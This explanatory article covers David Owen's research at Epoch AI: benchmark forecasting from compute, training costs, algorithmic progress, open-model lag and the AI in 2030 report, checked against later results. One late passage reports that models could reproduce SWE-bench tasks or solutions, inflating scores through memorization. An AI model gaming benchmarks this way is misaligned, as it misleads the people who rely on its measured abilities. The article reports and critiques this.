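# David Owen's career and research at Epoch AI

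## David Owen's career, employer and co-authors

David Owen is a senior researcher at Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that measures and forecasts progress in artificial intelligence. Much of his work there is about how well past AI systems predict future ones. In 2023 he tested whether benchmark scores are predictable, and in 2024 he interviewed AI researchers about the automation of their own jobs. He also worked on a 2025 report that extrapolates current trends to 2030, and he ran an experiment on whether AI can invent machine learning methods. He has co-written several papers on the inputs to AI progress.

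Epoch AI's staff page listed David Owen as a Senior Researcher in March 2026. Most of what is known about his earlier career comes from a three-sentence author note in his *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024). He has a background in machine learning and computer vision (AI for images and video), and before Epoch he worked on AI models for surgical video in an industrial research lab. The note doesn't include his university, his degree, the lab's name or the date he joined Epoch. His papers show only that he had joined by June 2023, when the benchmark study, his earliest known paper for Epoch, came out. One aggregator site lists 2022 as the year he joined, which is plausible because a study takes months to write, but an aggregator is weak evidence. Because David Owen is a common name, a publication is safe to attribute to him only if it carries the Epoch affiliation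 or Epoch published it.

### Epoch AI

Epoch mostly publishes databases of AI models, chips and data centers, along with benchmarks, short analyses and longer forecasts. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) said it had 21 full-time staff, and had raised $10.3 million and spent $5 million that year. In early 2025 it left its fiscal sponsor, the organization that had housed it legally and financially, and it now has its own board.

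Epoch gets some of its income from the companies whose progress it measures. OpenAI commissioned the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. Google DeepMind commissioned the report forecasting AI in 2030, and has a stake in its conclusions. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, funded Owen's interviews. These ties don't make the work wrong, and Epoch publishes its funders, clients and conflicts of interest.

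### Basic concepts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI models. The top tier of FrontierMath, for example, consists of 50 research-level problems. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, their scores no longer distinguish them. Partly for that reason, Epoch introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in October 2025. It draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and combines at least four scores per model into a single number.

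Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second.) Researchers usually approximate training compute as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. For example, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

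An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two orders of magnitude are a factor of a hundred. Something that grows 2.4-fold a year gains 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, so it takes a little over two and a half years to grow tenfold.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's prediction error from its size and the amount of its training data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a version that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

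L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for having a finite model and finite data, and they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers find A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to existing models. The gains come slowly. If α is 0.3, for example, making a model ten times larger halves the middle term and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged.

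### Joint work on compute, cost and algorithms

Owen is a co-author of four Epoch studies from 2023 and 2024, but not the first author of any. Ben Cottier is first author of three. Anson Ho and Tamay Besiroglu are joint first authors of the fourth, whose nine authors also include Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's executive director. The bylines do not show who did which part of the work. All four studies are now out of date because their data stop in 2023 or 2024, but Epoch has kept measuring most of the same things.

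In the earliest of them, *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) compared companies using Epoch's estimates of training compute and 66,175 publications from 2010 to mid-2023 in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly papers. They also traced the techniques used in the ten largest publicly documented language models to the companies that introduced them. Google, OpenAI and Meta led overall. Developers of the ten models had adopted Google's techniques most often and OpenAI's about a third as often. OpenAI had the largest training run, GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both OpenAI and Meta had increased the compute of their largest runs roughly a million-fold in six years, compared with about four thousand-fold for notable AI systems in general.

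Chinese companies did worse on citations per author, except for SenseTime, which had 37 to Microsoft's 26. This comparison is less reliable than the one on compute. Much Chinese research appears in places that OpenAlex does not cover, as Cottier and colleagues acknowledged, and Tencent had received more patents since 2010 than either Microsoft or Google.

Anthropic's case suggests that compute was the more useful measure. In 2023 the company was too young to appear in the publication counts, but the compute data already ranked its Claude 2 model third in the world. Three years later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They also report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Cottier still works on the subject, and in a November 2026 report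 for Epoch AI he estimated that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world.

There were few public estimates of the cost of large training runs when Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) worked with Stanford researchers to build a cost model for *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They applied it to 41 frontier models, defined as those among the ten most compute-intensive at their release. Because a company can reuse its chips after a training run, they counted only the value the chips lost during each run, assuming a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year. They then added the costs of networking and energy.

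On this accounting, GPT-4 cost $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million. GPT-4's figure excludes staff, failed experiments and the purchase of the hardware, which alone cost about $800 million. For the whole development of four models, the team found that staff pay (including equity) made up 29% to 49% of the cost and energy 2% to 6%.

The estimated growth rate is more reliable than any single cost estimate. Costs rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. A separate calculation using cloud rental prices gave costs about twice as high on average but nearly the same growth, 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continued, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

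That date is now a few weeks away. Epoch AI's latest spending figures cover whole companies, so they don't show what one training run costs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that level of spending, it can afford a billion-dollar training run. Epoch estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The forecast may even have been too slow, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that developers would come close to spending $1 billion on a training run in 2024.

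Better methods can stand in for some of this spending, and Ho and colleagues set out to measure how much. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two collections of English text that researchers have used as tests for years. Then they changed the scaling law so that each passing year makes a model act as if it were larger than it is:

N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

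Y is the year of publication, Y₀ a reference year and α′ the rate of progress. Training data are modeled the same way. Compute is proportional to N times D, so if effective model size doubles every T_N months and effective data every T_D months, effective compute doubles every T_C months, where 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

The fit gave a T_C of 8.4 months, meaning that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so compute needs could fall more than sixfold in a year or by less than half. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the formula, and the ten best gave a similar median, 7.8 months, with an even wider interval.

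They also compared the effects of better algorithms and greater scale. From 2014 to 2023, better algorithms improved performance about as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while actual compute grew around a million-fold. In a second calculation, scale accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement. The transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

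The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and the dataset shows no gain close to that size. New methods and larger models also tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate with any regression, and the formula cannot distinguish a better algorithm from cleaner training data. The paper appeared in the proceedings of NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference, and later work on the same question cites it, including *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The 2024 paper's estimate stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, get much of their ability after pretraining. Ho studied the contribution of reasoning models separately in 2025, and Epoch AI named compute efficiency as a research topic for 2026.

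### How far open models lag behind

The last of the four studies, *How far behind are open models?* (2024), examines how long it takes for a capability sold by one company to appear in a model anyone can download. Such models are called open-weight because their developers release the parameters, or weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) credits the study to Cottier, Josh You, Natalia Martemianova and Owen. Cottier told TIME that the best open model matched closed ones with a lag of about one year. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that the lag ranges from 5 to 22 months depending on the task.

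Other Epoch staff have since estimated much shorter lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Some of the drop from a year probably comes from a change in how the lag is measured, because the 2026 estimate compares models on the ECI as a whole. The lag is longer on narrower tests, at six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

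Even seven months is surprisingly little given the difference in resources. Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter by Ho. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has an ECI score of 150 and a training compute of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though Epoch labels the compute figure speculative. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released less than six months later, scores 148 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the GPT-5 estimate is right, Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5's score with about an eleventh of the compute.

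If compute needs halve every eight months, six months of progress should save well under half, so something else must explain the rest. Algorithms may be improving faster than they did before 2023, or the gains may come from training after pretraining, which the 2024 paper did not cover. Another possibility, discussed in Ho's newsletter, is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower that does this avoids paying for the leader's discoveries, so its compute bill understates the cost of getting there first.

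## Predicting benchmark scores from training compute

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but loss alone doesn't tell people what they usually want to know, such as whether the model can follow a legal argument or fix a program. Owen studied this problem in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, which Epoch AI published in June 2023, with a paper version in January 2024. He wanted to find out how well someone who had seen only the smaller models could have predicted the larger models' scores.

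His data covered 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, across five orders of magnitude of compute, with scores on two benchmarks, BIG-Bench and MMLU. BIG-Bench is a collection of 204 tasks, from mathematics to movie recommendation, by 450 authors. When it came out in 2022, the best language models averaged less than 20 on a scale where human experts should come close to 100, according to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024). BIG-Bench Hard is a subset of 23 tasks that excludes every task on which the best model already beat the average human rater, according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). MMLU has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

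### Scaled compute

Owen first estimated each model's loss L from its size N and training data D with the standard scaling law, L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ. He then converted that loss to scaled compute, the training compute needed to reach it with the best balance of model size and data. Raw compute is a worse measure because developers often train a small model on far more data than the optimum. The small model takes less compute to run, but a larger one could have reached the same loss with less training compute.

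Finding scaled compute means minimizing 6ND while holding L fixed. At the minimum, αA/Nᵅ equals βB/Dᵝ, which means that one percent more parameters lowers the loss as much as one percent more data. If l stands for L − E, the part of the loss that scale can remove, the solution is:

N_opt = (A(α + β) / (lβ))^(1/α)

D_opt = (B(α + β) / (lα))^(1/β)

Scaled compute is then 6 × N_opt × D_opt. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) adopts the measure from Owen and gives this solution in an appendix.

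Meta trained Llama 2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, using 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimates constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658) that put the model's loss at about 2.06. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 380 billion tokens would reach the same loss with 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, so the scaled compute of Llama 2 7B is about half its real compute.

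Owen's study came out before those constants and presumably used the original ones from 2022. Besiroglu and colleagues showed that the original fit was faulty, because the fitting program had stopped too early and the published values were rounded too heavily. The original fit implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit gives about 20, a ratio that *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed. For Llama 2 7B, the old constants give a scaled compute of 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. An error of that size hardly matters on a chart that spans five orders of magnitude. More seriously, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula itself predicts the loss of large models poorly from small ones, and does worse as the gap in compute grows.

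### The back-test

The next step was to fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the benchmark scores. In its simplest form the curve is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of scaled compute, and a and b come from the fit. The score rises slowly at first, then steeply, and levels off as it nears 100%.

Owen tested how well such a curve predicts by holding out the models with the most scaled compute, fitting the curve to the rest and comparing its predictions with the held-out models' actual scores. In an invented example, three models with scaled compute of 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP score 12%, 27% and 50%. The curve through them has b = 1 and a = −23, and predicts 73% at 10²⁴ FLOP. If the held-out model at 10²⁴ FLOP scores 67%, the error is 6 percentage points.

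When Owen predicted BIG-Bench Hard scores one order of magnitude of training compute ahead, his average error was six points. The error grew gradually with distance. For individual BIG-Bench tasks, the paper gives an average error of 18 points. A minority of very bad predictions accounts for much of that, since the error was below 10% for more than half of the tasks, according to Epoch AI's summary. Predictions for multiple-choice tasks were especially likely to be wrong. Even so, the task predictions were clearly better than chance, and better than using each task's average score.

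Aggregate scores are easier to predict partly because errors cancel when models do better than expected on some tasks and worse on others. Sudden jumps on single tasks also affect the aggregate less. On some tasks, models score close to zero over a wide range of compute and then improve sharply, which researchers call emergence. A curve fitted to the near-zero scores gives almost no information about when the improvement will come. But in an average of 23 tasks, one task that goes from 0 to 100% adds only about 4 points, and if the tasks jump at different scales, the average rises smoothly.

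For the same reason, the method can't predict further progress on a benchmark until models have made some. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one model scores 1% at 10²⁰ FLOP and another scores 2% at 10²¹ FLOP. The sigmoid through those points gives 14% at 10²⁴ FLOP. If the second model had scored 3%, the prediction would be 47%. One percentage point of noise at the bottom of the curve is enough to make a forecast useless three orders of magnitude of compute ahead.

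### What happened to the BIG-Bench forecast

Owen also estimated that if the trend continued, BIG-Bench scores would pass 80%, which he took as human level, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, with about a 90% chance of reaching that level by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

On BIG-Bench Hard, models reached the threshold with less compute than forecast. Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) lists scores of 83.6% for Gemini Ultra and 83.1% for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third of the forecast amount, and its scaled compute cannot be higher than its real compute. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a model above the threshold probably existed three months before Owen published. The comparison is rough because Google's test covered only the Hard subset and had the models write out their reasoning before answering, which tends to raise scores on these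 tasks.

The outer bound held by a wide margin. By early 2025, the best models had near-perfect scores on many BIG-Bench Hard tasks, and researchers had built a harder replacement. The largest training run at the time on Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP was Grok-3's, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Unsurprisingly, the central forecast was too cautious. The scaling law predicts the same loss for a given model size (N) and amount of training data (D) regardless of the training year, but the compute needed to reach a given loss had been halving about every eight months. The method also leaves out training after pretraining. Models will therefore tend to reach a forecast score with less compute than predicted.

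Owen's forecast is hard to test on newer models because their developers rarely disclose size or training data. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found no estimate of training compute for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every closed 2026 release in the sample. Epoch AI fills some of the gaps by reversing a method like Owen's. It fits a sigmoid relating compute to score on each benchmark, then uses a model's score to estimate its compute. For models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Checking Owen's forecast against them would be circular, and Epoch doesn't make them for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on the compute they use while answering.

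### Measured ability instead of compute

Scaled compute depends only on a model's size and data, so it misses any advantage from better algorithms or cleaner text. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, published in 2024, dealt with this by using measured ability as the predictor. They took the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component, roughly general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three explained about 97%. Their model has two parts:

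S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

score ≈ σ(w·S + c)

S is the set of abilities, C is training compute and σ is the sigmoid. The constants w and c are specific to the task. The constants θ_f and ν_f are specific to the model family f, so one family can have more ability than another at the same compute.

This made some of the sudden jumps predictable. On four BIG-Bench tasks known for emergence, Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones. Using measured ability instead of training compute as the predictor cut the typical (root-mean-square) error from about 35 points to 10 on two-digit multiplication, and from 14 to 6 on questions in Persian. Predictions they registered in May 2024 also held up on 20 models released by September. Part of what looks like emergence thus comes from plotting a few models against a poor measure of scale. However, the forecaster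 must first test the model, or smaller members of its family, on other benchmarks, while Owen's method needs only the planned size and data, which a developer knows before training starts.

Pimpale and colleagues then compared six forecasting methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. Each method starts from scaled compute or from release date. It either predicts the score directly or first predicts a general measure of ability, which can be the first principal component or an Elo rating, a chess-style score based on which of two answers users prefer. They fitted each method to earlier models and tested it on the best of the later ones, with these root-mean-square errors in percentage points:

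| Intermediate measure | From scaled compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

In their introduction, Pimpale and colleagues write that methods that predict directly from compute (citing Owen) or from release date are either less accurate or not systematically evaluated. Owen's method can be called direct even though it goes through loss, because he calculated the loss from N and D, which adds no new measurement of the model. The table only partly supports their criticism. The direct compute method is less than 4 points worse than the best method, and adding Elo to it makes it much worse. Pimpale and colleagues also write that Owen could predict aggregate scores but not individual tasks, which is a stronger claim than his own conclusion.

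The small differences in the table mean little, because few models are at the frontier and some test periods lasted only two months. The table's figures are also not comparable with Owen's 6 points, which is an average absolute error on different data. For their own forecasts of software, cybersecurity and research benchmarks, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo, because developers had mostly stopped publishing training compute. Release date can stand in for increases in compute and improvements in algorithms only while both continue at their usual pace.

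Compute still has some predictive value where it is known. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of open-weight models and fitted a sigmoid in log compute to the scores near the top of the range at each level of compute. On BIG-Bench Hard and three other benchmarks, a curve fitted to one period still described the next, with the share of models below it within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the curve. These results give limited support to Owen's approach because they cover only the range of compute used to fit the curves. A flat line that ignored compute had an average calibration error of 3.6%, compared with 2.2% for the sigmoid.

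### Joining benchmarks on one scale

All these methods have trouble once models get nearly everything right on a benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of the five authors work there. The formula is another sigmoid:

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

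C_m is the capability of model m (not its compute), D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues cite Owen for the S-shaped curve and for the point that scores are hard to forecast before they reach its steep part. They had the same problem with new benchmarks, whose difficulty they probably overestimate because hardly any model has done well on them yet.

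A single number can't fully describe a model. Claude models, for instance, scored higher than the formula predicts on a programming benchmark and lower on one that involves images. The method can also be used to estimate algorithmic progress. The central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, more than twice the rate in the 2024 paper on language models, but estimates from different model families range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

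This method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, still including BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and illustrates the effect of the slope with WeirdML and ARC-AGI. The two are about equally difficult, but a model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The calculation uses benchmark scores alone and assumes nothing about compute or release date, so Epoch can rate closed models that Owen's method cannot.

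Forecasting with the index means extending its past trend, which has already changed slope once. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that a forecast from September 2024 would have been slightly too low, because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) back-tested eight kinds of trend curve on four measures of progress. On three of them, including the index, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

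Epoch AI estimates that the index has grown by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for other models. Claude Fable 5 set a new high of 162 in June 2026, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

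## Forecasting AI and science to 2030

Owen's largest forecasting project is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that extends recent trends in computing, money, data and power to the end of the decade and works out what the resulting AI could do for science. Neither the report nor its website summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, has a byline, though one online bibliography credits the summary to Owen (2025) alone. The report's disclaimer refers to "the authors", so other people at Epoch probably contributed.

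According to the same disclaimer, Google DeepMind commissioned the work but does not necessarily endorse its conclusions. DeepMind also built several of the systems the report uses as examples of AI in science, including AlphaFold for proteins and GenCast for weather.

### The argument from compute

The argument starts from training compute, which has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch AI expected this growth to continue as long as investors kept paying for it, and found no shortage of data, chips or power that would clearly stop it before 2030. On benchmarks where models have begun to make progress, more compute has usually brought higher scores, so those scores should keep rising. Revenue from better AI would then pay for more compute.

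The main forecast is that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. This matches fourfold annual growth for five years (4⁵ = 1,024), while fivefold growth would give 3,125. The report puts the largest training run of 2030 at about 10²⁹ FLOP, which would have taken the biggest AI cluster of 2020 over 3,000 years. That total fits the thousandfold forecast only loosely, because it is about 220 times the estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Grok-3 had already used by early 2025.

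Chip supply is a tighter limit than the report suggests. Epoch expected the world's AI computing capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year, so training runs could grow faster only by taking a larger share of it. One frontier run used about 2.5% of the total in 2025. If runs grow fourfold a year, that share will reach 40% by 2030. If they grow fivefold, it would pass 100%, so runs would also have to get longer, but the report tentatively forecasts that their length will level off.

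The hardware for a cluster big enough for the largest models of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP. Any one model's share of that would be in the billions. AI companies' revenues had been growing two- to threefold a year, and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if that continued.

### What could stop the growth

Data looked like an obvious limit. Leading language models' training sets had grown 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated that people have written between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens of public text, which developers might use up around 2027. Images, video and audio could expand the supply tenfold or more, though it's unclear how much they would improve the abilities people pay for.

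Synthetic data, which AI models generate, seemed more promising. To train its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-made data with checkable answers, from which the model generated trillions of tokens. This works best in fields such as programming, where a computer can easily check an answer even if finding it is hard. The main doubt is whether a model can generate data that teaches it something far from what it already knows.

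Power was a harder problem. The largest training runs already drew more than 100 megawatts. If that continued to grow 2.1-fold a year, they would need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than all but the largest power plants produce. Epoch AI acknowledged that runs beyond a few gigawatts might be logistically impossible by then. But developers had begun to split training among several data centers, and they could add solar panels with batteries, or off-grid gas generators, fairly quickly. Epoch AI concluded that power was unlikely to limit growth before 2028 and that the problem seemed solvable after that.

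The report is less careful about AI's total electricity use. It gives two figures for AI's share of world electricity demand in 2030, 1.2% and 2.4%. The second assumes that consumption doubles every year from 10 terawatt-hours in 2023 and reaches 640 in 2030. But seven doublings give 1,280, or nearly 5% of demand.

Epoch AI expected the compute used for training and for inference, which means running finished models, to grow together, because a better-trained model needs less computation to do the same work. Some people expected companies to shift compute from training to inference instead. In the report's example, a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If it used 10 units for training, it could get the same results with 10 units of inference, reducing its total from 101 units to 20.

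That left investment as the biggest uncertainty. Investors could lose confidence if AI stopped improving, or because of a recession, a war or strict regulation. Progress could also be faster than forecast, especially if AI took over much of AI research.

### Forecasts for four fields

To forecast benchmark scores, Epoch AI kept only the models that were plausibly the best when they came out. It rescaled their scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1, then fitted a sigmoid to the scores over time. The report cites Owen's earlier back-test in support, but that test used curves based on compute. The report's curves use only dates, so they can't show how much of the progress depends on compute.

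| Benchmark | Tasks | Forecast date for solving it |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in open-source software | 2026 |
| RE-Bench | Research engineering problems that take a person about eight hours | 2027 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics problems up to expert level, with answers a computer can check | As early as 2027 |
| PoseBusters | Predicting how a small molecule fits against a protein | Within a few years |
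| ProtocolQA | Open-ended questions about laboratory procedures | By 2030 |

Epoch expected that by 2030 AI would fix software bugs, add features and write difficult scientific programs on its own, if the problem was well defined. It was much less sure about open-ended projects, such as designing a new database, which no benchmark covered thoroughly.

Epoch expected mathematicians to have at least an assistant as useful as the ones programmers had in 2025. It would check calculations, fill in the details of proof sketches and translate proofs into a form that a computer can verify. Epoch gave autonomously proving a substantial new theorem as an example of a task on which larger models had not yet shown much improvement, but still thought it plausible that AI would do this before 2030. Richard Borcherds, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, had guessed that AI would overtake people at mathematical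 research in about ten years.

Molecular biology has two kinds of AI: specialized tools such as AlphaFold, and general assistants that read papers and help plan experiments. Epoch expected both to improve, but faster on some problems than others. Predictions of whether any two proteins will interact still included many false positives, and better training data would have to come from slow laboratory work.

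AI weather models were already 10% to 30% better than the best conventional methods at forecasting temperature, wind and other key variables. GenCast, an AI model, produces a forecast in eight minutes on one chip, while conventional methods take hours on a supercomputer. AI models still depend on conventional ones, though, because they learn from historical records that conventional models helped to produce. Epoch expected the next gains to come in predicting rare events such as hurricanes, but it didn't set a verifiable target.

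### Productivity and the slow parts of science

As a minimum, Epoch AI forecast that AI assistants would make scientists 10% to 20% more productive at work that doesn't involve experiments. The figure comes from trials with programmers who used GitHub's Copilot, an early coding assistant. Of the seven studies of programmers that Epoch AI cites, six found gains of 20% to 70%. The seventh, arguably the most thorough, found that AI slowed programmers down by about 20%. Calling 10% a minimum is therefore a judgment. It's reasonable because the tools have improved since those trials, but it assumes that AI will help with a biologist's desk work about as much as it helps with programming.

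Small gains of this kind would add up across an economy. In Epoch's model, people can do about a third of US work remotely. Raising output by 10% in half of those tasks would add about 1% to GDP, and doubling it would add 6% to 10%. The other tasks limit the gain because they become bottlenecks. For example, a software company that doubles its programming without doing more selling won't usually double its revenue.

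Epoch also checked whether there would be enough chips for AI to do the world's remote work. The world has about three billion workers, who work a third of the time, and about a quarter of their tasks can be done remotely. About 250 million people are therefore doing such tasks at any moment, and one H100, a leading Nvidia chip of the time, for each of them would be 250 million chips. If the trend continued, there would be the equivalent of 600 million H100s by 2030, with at least half probably available for inference.

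Laboratory work and regulation would delay some of the benefits. A new drug typically takes eight years to get through trials and approval, so most drugs approved in 2030 would already have been in trials when the report came out. About half of candidates fail at each of the three trial phases, so only about one in eight passes them all. AI could raise that share by finding better candidates. It could also shorten the research before trials, which took a median of 28 years in one study of new drug targets, but neither improvement would affect the drugs available by 2030.

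### Compute and software in late 2026

The forecasts for inputs have held so far. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, a little faster than the 2.3-fold trend. At that rate, training runs could grow fivefold a year until 2030 and still use only about two thirds of total capacity. It is hard to tell whether they are growing that fast, since the leading companies rarely publish their training compute.

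The SWE-bench forecast came true on schedule. The best score was around 70% when the report appeared, and in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9%. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark considers the benchmark effectively finished, though he co-founded Anthropic.

Overfitting is a serious objection to this result. Developers may tune a model to a benchmark, or accidentally train it on the answers, which raises its score faster than its ability. Epoch AI anticipated this objection and argued that older benchmarks had the same problem, yet solving them still coincided with real progress.

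The problem turned out to be large on SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because one of OpenAI's models often failed them. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. One test, for example, required a function name that the task description never mentioned. A model that scores 93.9% on the 500 tasks fails only about 30, so it must pass at least 50 of the faulty ones. Some of those passes may be good guesses, but memorization is a likely explanation for many. OpenAI found that models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce details of some tasks or their published solutions.

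The score therefore overstates what the models can do, but the improvement is real. On CORE-Bench, where an AI has to reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025, according to Clark. Newer tests leave more room for improvement. GPT-6 Astra scores 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, up from 22.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is fast progress toward the forecast about scientific software. The RE-Bench forecast isn't due until 2027, so it's too early to judge.

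### Mathematics in 2026

AI improved at mathematics faster than Epoch had forecast. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%, when Epoch ran it on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. By January 2026, models had collectively solved 17 of the 48 private problems, Epoch AI reported. Claude Fable 5 then scored 88% on a revised version of that tier and 87% on the easier tiers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Later in 2026, before 2027, the early end of Epoch's forecast, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on the hardest tier, according to results published with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

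OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original top-tier problems and their solutions. But five of the eight problems that its GPT-5 Pro solved in at least one of two runs were among the 20 that Epoch had kept from OpenAI. OpenAI's access also can't explain the score of Claude Fable 5, which comes from a competitor.

Epoch AI itself raised another objection, that a high FrontierMath score might be weak evidence of a model's ability to do research. Most research mathematics consists of proofs, but many FrontierMath problems ask for a number, which a model might find by brute force without understanding the problem.

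New theorems are better evidence on this point than any benchmark. In early 2026, AI's results were still modest. Clark recounts that a team using Google's Gemini tried about 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and found 13 solutions, only one of which the team considered mathematically interesting.

Much stronger results followed within months. For over a decade, mathematicians could prove only that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this limit to 240, and with GPT-6 Astra's help it fell to 186. OpenAI also credits Astra with improving part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years.

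AI was proving substantial theorems about a year after Epoch said it could plausibly do so before 2030. Epoch could not have predicted the date by extrapolation, because there was no systematic benchmark for proving new theorems. It acknowledged this limit and presented its benchmark forecasts as a minimum.

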